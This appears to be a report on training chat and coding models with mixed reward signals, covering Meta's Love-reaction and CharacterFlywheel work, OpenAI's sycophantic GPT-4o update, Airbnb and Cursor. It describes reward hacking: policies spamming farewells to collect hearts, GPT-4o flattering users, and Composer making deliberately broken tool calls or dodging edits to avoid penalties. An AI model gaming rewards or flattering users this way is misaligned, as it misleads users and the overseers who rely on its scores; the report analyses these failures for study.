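This weighting picked the better answer in 88.5% of the safety comparisons in RewardBench, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a small trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five groups of prompts, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Li and colleagues didn't train a policy with these rewards, so the effect on a finished model is unknown.

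Entropy also isn't a general measure of reliability. A rule that spreads its grades evenly over five levels has high entropy but could still rank every answer correctly. The paper's proof covers only rules that don't give better answers higher grades, and such rules are useless whatever their entropy. The correlation may therefore be specific to these ten rules and the model that applied them. Even a perfect measure of reliability wouldn't show how important a rule is.

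### Gates

When one requirement matters more than the others, a developer can make it a *gate*, so that another reward counts only if the answer passes:

gated reward = the reward if the answer passes, and 0 if it fails

Liu and colleagues tried this with the maths model by giving the length reward only to correct answers. These are the results on the difficult AIME problems for policies trained with their method of normalising:

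| | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Length reward for every short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward only for short, correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy, but more answers exceeded the limit. On the other four maths tests, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 percentage points, so the gate helped most where the problems were hardest.

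The policy check in the billing example could serve as a gate, but then no other reward could make up for its mistakes. If the database has the wrong purchase date, a correct reply fails the check and receives no gated reward, however good it is.

A gate also removes most of the other reward's signal when few answers pass. If 1 in 100 of the policy's answers passes and the policy writes answers in groups of 16, about 85% of the groups contain no passing answer. The gated reward is then 0 for every answer in those groups, so it can't help the policy improve.

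Giving failing answers a zero causes another problem when rewards can be negative, as Bradley–Terry scores often are. If an answer would score −1 after passing the gate, failing would raise that part of its reward to 0. The developer needs to shift the scores or give failing answers a value below any that a passing answer can get.

### Meta's Love reactions

Developers can use several rewards without adding them up for each answer by applying each reward to separate prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used this method to train its Meta AI chatbot on *Love reactions*, the hearts users can attach to an answer.

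They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to later use. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These links may not be causal, since people who enjoy chatting may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

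The training used three reward models, each with its own prompts:

| Reward | What the reward model learned from | Prompts for training the policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Annotators' comparisons | Instructions and reasoning tasks from annotators and users | 0.7 |
| Safety | Annotators' comparisons, focused on safety violations | Prompts designed to provoke harmful answers | 0.3 |
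| Love | Users' hearts | Users' prompts | 0, 0.1 or 0.3 |

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so a random sample of a million messages would contain about 1,000 hearts. Han and colleagues instead built a dataset of a million examples in which 100,000, or 10%, had a heart. This gives the reward model many more positive examples, but it also inflates the probabilities the model predicts.

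The size of the effect is easiest to see in odds, meaning the chance of a heart divided by the chance of no heart. The odds are 0.001/0.999 in real use and 0.1/0.9 in the training data, which is 111 times higher. If the sampling changes nothing else, a well-fitted model's predicted odds are therefore 111 times the real odds for every message:

| Real chance of a heart | Predicted chance |
|---|---|
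| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 18% |
| 1% | 53% |

The order stays the same, so the model can still pick the answer most likely to get a heart. To recover real probabilities, a developer has to divide the predicted odds by 111. The shift also matters for a weighted sum, because the gap between the first and last rows has grown from 0.9 percentage points to 43. A different share of positives would change how much Love counted, even with the same weight.

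Training on hearts caused other problems in the reward model. Every message without a heart counted as a negative, so the model's predictions reflect both how satisfied users were and how inclined they were to leave hearts. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model also gave low scores to some justified refusals and distinguished poorly between true and false answers. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract it.

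To train the policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote four answers to each prompt. The reward model for that prompt scored them, and the policy learned from the highest-scoring answer, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Multiplying every Love score by ten wouldn't change which answer scored highest, so differences in scale matter less here than they would if the scores were added together.

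The rewards can still conflict, because one policy learns from all three sets of prompts. If it learns a cheerful manner on the Love prompts, it may use the same manner elsewhere. On the Love prompts, neither of the other reward models checks the chosen answer. The paper doesn't explain how the weights work with separate prompt sets, and in one place it calls the method "linear mixing". Presumably the weights determine how much each task counts in training.

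Before training with the Love model, Han and colleagues checked it against A/B tests of ten earlier chatbots. Its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts. With only ten chatbots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. But none of the ten had been trained to raise the Love score, so the test couldn't show what would happen once a policy started to exploit the score.

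They then compared three versions of the new policy in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each. These are the results of that test and of separate offline checks:

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

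The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 9.7% gain is less certain, since the paper's 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but the experiment assigned whole users to a version, and one user can send many prompts. An interval that accounted for this would probably be wider and could include zero.

Han and colleagues report the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret: if every answer's score fell by 0.25, the average drop with the higher Love weight, annotators would prefer the old answer about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points. The paper gives no margin of error, so some of that increase may be chance. Even so, the introduction's claim of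 a 28% gain "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" doesn't match these results.

The policy with the higher Love weight had also learned to use farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract hearts. Users often send hearts at the end of good conversations, and saying goodbye is much easier than making a conversation good. When one user typed gibberish, the policy said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition from the policy with the lower weight, but the share of its messages containing "bye" had still nearly tripled. Both policies asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

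As a remedy, Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is high. A farewell could then earn the reward when the user was leaving, but not in reply to gibberish. Both reward models would have to score the same answer, which using separate prompt sets had avoided.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI also used a reward based on users' reactions to train the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers.

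The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two changes each raise the flattering answer's relative score by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.1, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, even though the primary reward is the same. Testing each change separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

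In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The account includes no experiment that separates the changes, so it doesn't establish how much the thumbs signal contributed. Meta's three versions are better evidence about the effect of a user signal, because they differed only in the weight on Love.

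OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem for several reasons:

- The offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy.
- The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so they partly measured what the new signal had rewarded.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

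The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These measures cover how OpenAI tests, approves and announces a model, but not how much weight the thumbs signal should have in training.

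## Running a system on mixed feedback in production

A company that trains on its users' feedback has to keep doing so, because each new model changes the conversations that the next one learns from. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 rounds of this work at Meta. The product lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create AI characters and chat with them. People use it mostly for company and entertainment, so most replies have no correct answer that a program could check. Meta launched the product in July 2024 after seven trial versions, then released eight more versions over the next eight months.

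The robot simulations of Metz and Baur and their colleagues differ from this product on every point that matters for combining feedback:

| | In the simulations | At Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A hidden formula scores the finished policy | No formula exists, so Meta measures how much people chat |
| Data | One fixed set of feedback | New conversations every day, half of each written by a recent version |
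| Type of feedback | The researchers choose it | Annotators do what Meta asks, but users react as they like and mostly don't |
| Errors | The program draws them separately for each type | Someone enjoying a conversation is likelier to react, continue and come back, whatever the last reply was like |

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an Atari experiment that shows what can go wrong when the formula is missing. Researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. The researchers could see the collapse because Atari games have a built-in score. Meta's nearest substitute for that score is an A/B test, which takes a week and needs real users.

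### One development cycle

Meta set out to raise *engagement*, which it measured in two ways. In essence they are

breadth = average share of days on which a user chatted

depth = total messages sent / number of users who sent any

In an invented seven-day test with four users, one chats every day and sends 70 messages, one chats on two days and sends 10, and two never chat. Breadth, the share of user-days with a chat, is 9/28, or 32%. Depth, the number of messages per active user, is 80/2, or 40. If the lighter user leaves, breadth drops to 25% but depth rises to 70, so a team that tracked only depth would mistake the loss of a user for progress.

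A typical cycle after the launch goes like this:

1. Programs remove conversations that contain safety problems or identifying details.
2. Other programs drop near-duplicates and adjust the mix. At least 10% of the sample has to be the opening of a conversation, for example, and no character may supply more than 3%.
3. Annotators read a character's description and a conversation. They answer set questions, such as whether the reply refuses a harmless request, pick the more engaging of two replies, and rewrite bad ones. Some chat with the characters themselves and mildly provoke them to break their role.
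4. Engineers fit Bradley–Terry preference models to the comparisons. They also train smaller models to predict user signals, such as whether the user gives a thumbs-up or continues within 10 minutes.
5. The reward models pick the best of several replies to each prompt, and the policy learns to imitate those that score above a threshold. A small round of direct preference optimization follows, for urgent fixes to safety and style, and then reinforcement learning.
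6. Offline tests compare the candidate with the previous version. They include standard benchmarks, checks for faults such as lecturing the user, and *win rates*, meaning how often a reward model scores the new version's reply above the old one's.
7. An A/B test typically gives the old and new versions 10% of the traffic each for a week.

Nie and colleagues made the preference model the main reward because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas the team could control which replies annotators compared. For instance, they dropped pairs of replies that differed greatly in length or number of emojis, so that the preference model wouldn't just learn to score replies by length or emoji count.

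The checks in step 6 matter because an overall average can hide a serious failure. The characters often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. After the team added examples and comparisons aimed at this fault, the failure rate on a hard test set fell from 75% to 1.5%.

### How quickly preference data go out of date

Meta collected its comparisons in batches about a month apart and added each batch to the reward model's training data. The accuracy of the existing reward model on each new batch, before and after that update, shows how fast the data changed. "Static" comparisons concern the last reply in a finished conversation, and "interactive" ones come from annotators who are themselves chatting with the character.

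| New batch | Static, before | Static, after | Interactive, before | Interactive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

Nie and colleagues put accuracy on later batches at roughly 55–60% for static comparisons and 50–55% for interactive ones; random guessing would score 50% on either. A reward model only a month old could therefore barely predict which of two interactive replies an annotator would pick. Some of the improvement after retraining may come from learning the quirks of each batch, because a batch's test pairs probably share annotators and characters with its training pairs.

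More data of the old kind wouldn't necessarily have helped. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the first policy's outputs can be wrong for later policies even with unlimited data, if it can't represent people's preferences exactly. Suppose a reward model can only represent quality as a straight-line function of length. The first policy writes replies of 10 to 50 words, and people prefer the longer ones, so the line slopes upwards. Training then lengthens the replies to 200 words, where people want them shorter. A modest number of labels on these long replies would reverse the slope, but even a million more on the early replies would not.

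According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), training the policy too little between rounds of labeling wastes labels, but training it too much takes it into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

Old comparisons stayed useful at Meta. The December model scored 74.2% on September's static comparisons, slightly better than the September model's 72.5%. Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping the annotators' instructions nearly the same throughout, so that new labels didn't contradict old ones.

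Prompts also become outdated. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and one on prompts from earlier versions, and compared them in an A/B test. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Each prompt is an unfinished conversation, and the policy learns only to write the next reply. With old prompts, it learns to continue conversations that an earlier version began, which it will rarely see in use.

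Recent conversations also bring the system's own habits back into training. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the reward model's input so that it couldn't reward them. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the policy imitated the emojis in earlier turns of the conversations. The team now removes such habits from the prompts as well.

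Scores were hard to compare across prompts, which made it difficult to choose prompts to train on. Long conversations scored systematically lower regardless of quality, and picking the prompts with the lowest average scores gave role-play and romantic prompts four times their normal share. The team switched to picking prompts where the scores of several replies varied most, a measure that depends only on differences between replies to the same prompt.

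### When annotators disagree

Engagement is a matter of taste, so annotators often disagree. To find out how much this matters, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each of a set of pairs. They trained reward models on three versions of the labels and tested each model in two ways. These are the results for the type of preference model that Meta uses in training:

| Labels used for training | Tested on one random label per pair | Tested on unanimous pairs |
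|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, conflicts included | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The team's choice of labels made almost no difference in training but mattered a great deal in testing. Tests on the unanimous pairs showed a gain of about 4 percentage points, most of which did not show up in tests on the single labels.

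Random errors in test labels shrink every measured difference between reward models. If an annotator picks the better reply 70% of the time, a reward model that is right 70% of the time will match the label in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. One that is right 75% of the time will match it in 60%. The real gain of 5 points shows up as only 2, which could easily go undetected with a modest test set. But in training, random errors tend to average out over many pairs. A team with a limited budget should therefore label many training pairs once and use repeat labels for the test set.

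That advice assumes the disagreement is noise. If half the users like teasing characters and half hate them, unanimous pairs will rarely involve teasing, and a reward model could do well on the test without having learned anything about it. Nie and colleagues also caution that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement in training.

### Why Meta didn't train directly on user signals

Meta tried five user signals: continuing the conversation, the Love reaction, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. Nie and colleagues concluded that four biases made models of these signals unsuitable as rewards for reinforcement learning.

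Users often don't react to a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up only to the final answer. A reward model trained on these reactions scores the question low, even if the question made the answer possible, and so favours long replies that don't ask one.

Thumbs-up reactions cluster at the end of conversations, as hearts did in Meta's other study, so the model learns to favor flattery and goodbyes.

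The balance of positive and negative reactions also differs by task. Suppose 90% of reactions to generated pictures are positive, but only 60% of reactions to romantic role-play are. A model can then predict reactions fairly well just by recognising the task, without learning what makes a reply good.

The remaining bias comes from earlier turns. After 20 delightful messages, a user may well give a dull 21st a thumbs-up. A reward model trained on such ratings learns to detect whether the user is enjoying the conversation, but learns little about the quality of the latest reply.

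These errors all depend on what the policy does, and more data won't average them out. Correcting for the propensity to react could help with the uneven reaction rates, but it wouldn't separate the quality of a reply from the quality of the conversation before it.

Meta kept two of the models, for thumbs-up and for continuing, and uses them only to help rank the candidate replies in step 5. All candidates answer the same prompt, so a bonus for the task or the happy conversation mostly cancels out, but a bonus for goodbyes can still affect the ranking because one candidate may say goodbye while the others don't. Selection limits how much more common such replies become. If the program picks the best of eight replies, a kind of reply that a model writes 1 time in 1,000 can make up at most 8 in 1,000 of those selected. Reinforcement learning rewards such replies again at every step, so they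 can keep becoming more common.

The two signals may also partly correct each other. A goodbye tends to get a thumbs-up, but it scores poorly on continuing because it ends the conversation. A policy trained only to keep conversations going might learn to stop people from leaving, which would also be a problem. In a small study, though, both models largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better, so they may not add much. Nie and colleagues don't report a test comparing selection with direct training on these signals. Their case rests on the biases they saw and on the failure of version 12, and they don't explain how that failure is connected to user signals.

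### The failure of version 12

Version 12, released in November 2024, looked like the biggest improvement yet according to the reward model's win rate on user traffic. In the A/B test it brought no gain. The table gives the results of all eight releases after the launch, each compared with the version before it:

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
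| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| **12** | **+0.05%** | **−2.9%** | **70.7%** | **43.7%** |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Internal traffic consists of conversations that staff, contractors and specialists had with the characters. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. They say the policy learned to exploit a reward model trained on user traffic and got worse on other conversations. The paper is inconsistent about whether the two win rates come from one reward model on two sets of prompts or from two reward models trained on different data.

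The 95% interval for the change in depth, −5.6% to −0.2%, barely excludes zero, and one borderline fall among 16 results could be chance. The safer conclusion is that version 12 brought no improvement, although the reward model had predicted a large one.

Afterwards the team decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between the two win rates should count as a warning. The table supports the second rule much better than the first. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded 65% on user traffic and were among the most successful releases. Across the eight versions, the win rate on user traffic barely predicted the change in depth, with a correlation of about 0.1. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and never more than 11 for the others. The paper is also inconsistent about the limit. It claims that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, which isn't true of version 14, and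 elsewhere it gives the limit as 70%.

A gap between two measures helps only if they can fail separately. Meta's second kind of preference model, which compares two replies together instead of scoring each alone, gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8% on user traffic, too close to 70.7% to cause concern. Both models were built from the same Llama model and trained on the same comparisons, so they made the same mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* suggests tracking disagreement among several reward models as a sign of over-optimisation, and Meta's experience suggests that those models need different data. This single failure is weak evidence for any particular threshold.

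Human comparisons before the launch had already shown that the reward model overestimated the improvement between versions. Annotators compared six versions with their predecessors and preferred the new one 51.3% of the time on average, while the reward model's average win rate for those versions was 56.3%. The published results include no human comparisons after the launch, so engagement was the main outside check on the reward model.

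*CharacterFlywheel* reports in its abstract that seven of the eight releases raised engagement, but its table shows six that improved on both measures of engagement, and only four for which both gains are clearly above zero. Not all of the gains come from better use of feedback. Meta credits version 9's entire gain, a 1.7% increase in breadth, to the ability to generate pictures on request.

### Engagement and users' welfare

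For the billing assistant, a customer who comes back two days later with the same question is a sign of failure. Meta's measures would count two active days and extra messages. With a companion, the second visit could be a good sign, but a conversation log doesn't show whether the person enjoys the company or can't stop using it.

People's choices are an imperfect guide to what is good for them. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The people who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others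 to say that it gave the most useful advice. The paper also concludes that such assistants make dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. An A/B test on engagement would probably favour the sycophantic assistant, and if it ran for only seven days it couldn't detect harm that takes months to develop.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' posts about ChatGPT's flattery. Some feared that constant validation encourages people to cut off friends and family, and complained that the assistant never provides a reality check. Others said it had helped their mental health, and one poster who claimed to work in that field defended the affirming style. Posts like these show that both harm and benefit occur, but not how often.

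Meta's engagement work also reduced behavior that few users would want. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and the characters lectured people less. Nie and colleagues cite research that found companions reduce loneliness and research that catalogues the harm they do, but they report no measure of either. Surveying users some weeks after each A/B test would be one way to start measuring these effects.

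The objection is most serious for children. In January 2026, Meta said it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until an updated version was ready, according to The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*. Character.AI, a rival, had announced its own ban on teenagers the previous autumn. It faces several lawsuits, including one by a mother who says its chatbots pushed her son to kill himself. These are allegations about another company's product, and *CharacterFlywheel* does not show that optimising for engagement caused harm of this kind. But an engagement measure would count Meta's pause only as a loss, along with the daily time limits on teenagers' use of its apps in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), so somebody has to impose such limits from outside the measure.

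### Customer support at Airbnb

A system with a more definite job makes a useful comparison. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe software at Airbnb that suggests replies to customer-support staff. In the pilot, 40 staff members gave feedback on over 5,000 cases while they dealt with them. For each case they did four things:

- compared two suggested replies
- noted whether they would use the preferred one, and why
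- marked which of the retrieved help documents were relevant
- named any information that was missing

This feedback avoids several of Meta's problems. The staff can see the booking and the company's policies, and they judge every case in the pilot, not only the ones they especially liked. Their marks on documents train the search component, and their comparisons train the writing.

Comparisons alone did damage here too. A model trained on clear preferences wrote more helpful replies but cited the wrong documents more often. The team then kept only those comparisons where the staff member had also adopted the reply:

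| Training data | Helpfulness | Match with the documents that people cited |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clear preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clear preferences for adopted replies | 0.718 | 0.137 |

The filter fixed the citations but lost two-thirds of the gain in helpfulness. The real loss may be smaller than it looks, because one of the two graders behind the helpfulness score was a model trained on preferences. A professional's willingness to send a reply is a stricter test than whether the reply beats one alternative. This result is about the clearest evidence from production that a second type of feedback from the same people can correct the first, though it comes from one comparison without margins of error.

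Fresh data also mattered at Airbnb, and again worked best when combined with old data. Retraining on a mixture improved the precision of document search by 8% on historical cases and 4% on recent ones, compared with training on new data alone. The search model did best when its training data included labels that reviewers disputed, much as at Meta, but the model that ranks the search results did best with undisputed labels only.

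The best time to ask for feedback depends on its type. In about 2,000 further cases, some staff annotated during the conversation and others afterwards. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the immediate annotations about missing information and 63.9% of the later ones, presumably because people forget what they had to look up. For the other three tasks, the delay made no real difference.

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the median times for the four feedback tasks, which add up to just under 6 minutes per case. The averages add up to nearly 16 minutes, because some cases took far longer. At 11 cases a day, the work takes about one hour by the medians and almost three by the averages, though a few forms left open during breaks could inflate the averages. Zhao and colleagues report that the staff stayed as productive as colleagues who didn't annotate. None of the four types of feedback comes from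 customers, so the system could still learn to please the staff with replies that confuse customers.

### Training directly on what programmers do

Cursor trains Composer, an agent that edits code, on users' responses, an approach Meta decided against. Cursor's code-completion model also learns from accepted and rejected suggestions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that collecting the responses, updating Composer and testing it takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. In an A/B test, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. The company gives no margins of error.

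Code survival reflects what the user wants more closely than chat continuation does, which probably makes direct training safer, but direct training on it still led to reward hacking. Composer uses tools, for instance to read files, and the engineers at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a task has a 20% chance of success, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, whereas a discarded example carries no penalty. The policy therefore learned to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

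Later the policy began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Meta's thumbs-up model was instead biased against clarifying questions. In both cases the reward depended on which replies happened to receive feedback.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, so each hack works like a bug report. But this only works if someone notices the hack. The engineers caught the clarifying questions because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code, and the problem did not show up in the reward.

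GitHub had similar trouble with Copilot. Its early focus on acceptance rates risked favouring many short, simple suggestions. When GitHub later tried reinforcement learning, an early version wrote overlong completions full of comments, and the team added a penalty for them. It now releases a model only if several measures improve significantly in A/B tests. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that develops recommendation algorithms and follows much the same rule. The system treats A/B results as the authoritative reward, but a set of protected measures can block a release, because a change can improve an internal score while making the product worse in the long run.

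Even for code, feedback may become slower. Composer's users currently respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for several hours at a time. Users will then judge a finished piece of work, which is a clearer signal than a reaction to one edit. But these judgments will be fewer and arrive later, and one that takes a day is too late for a five-hour cycle.
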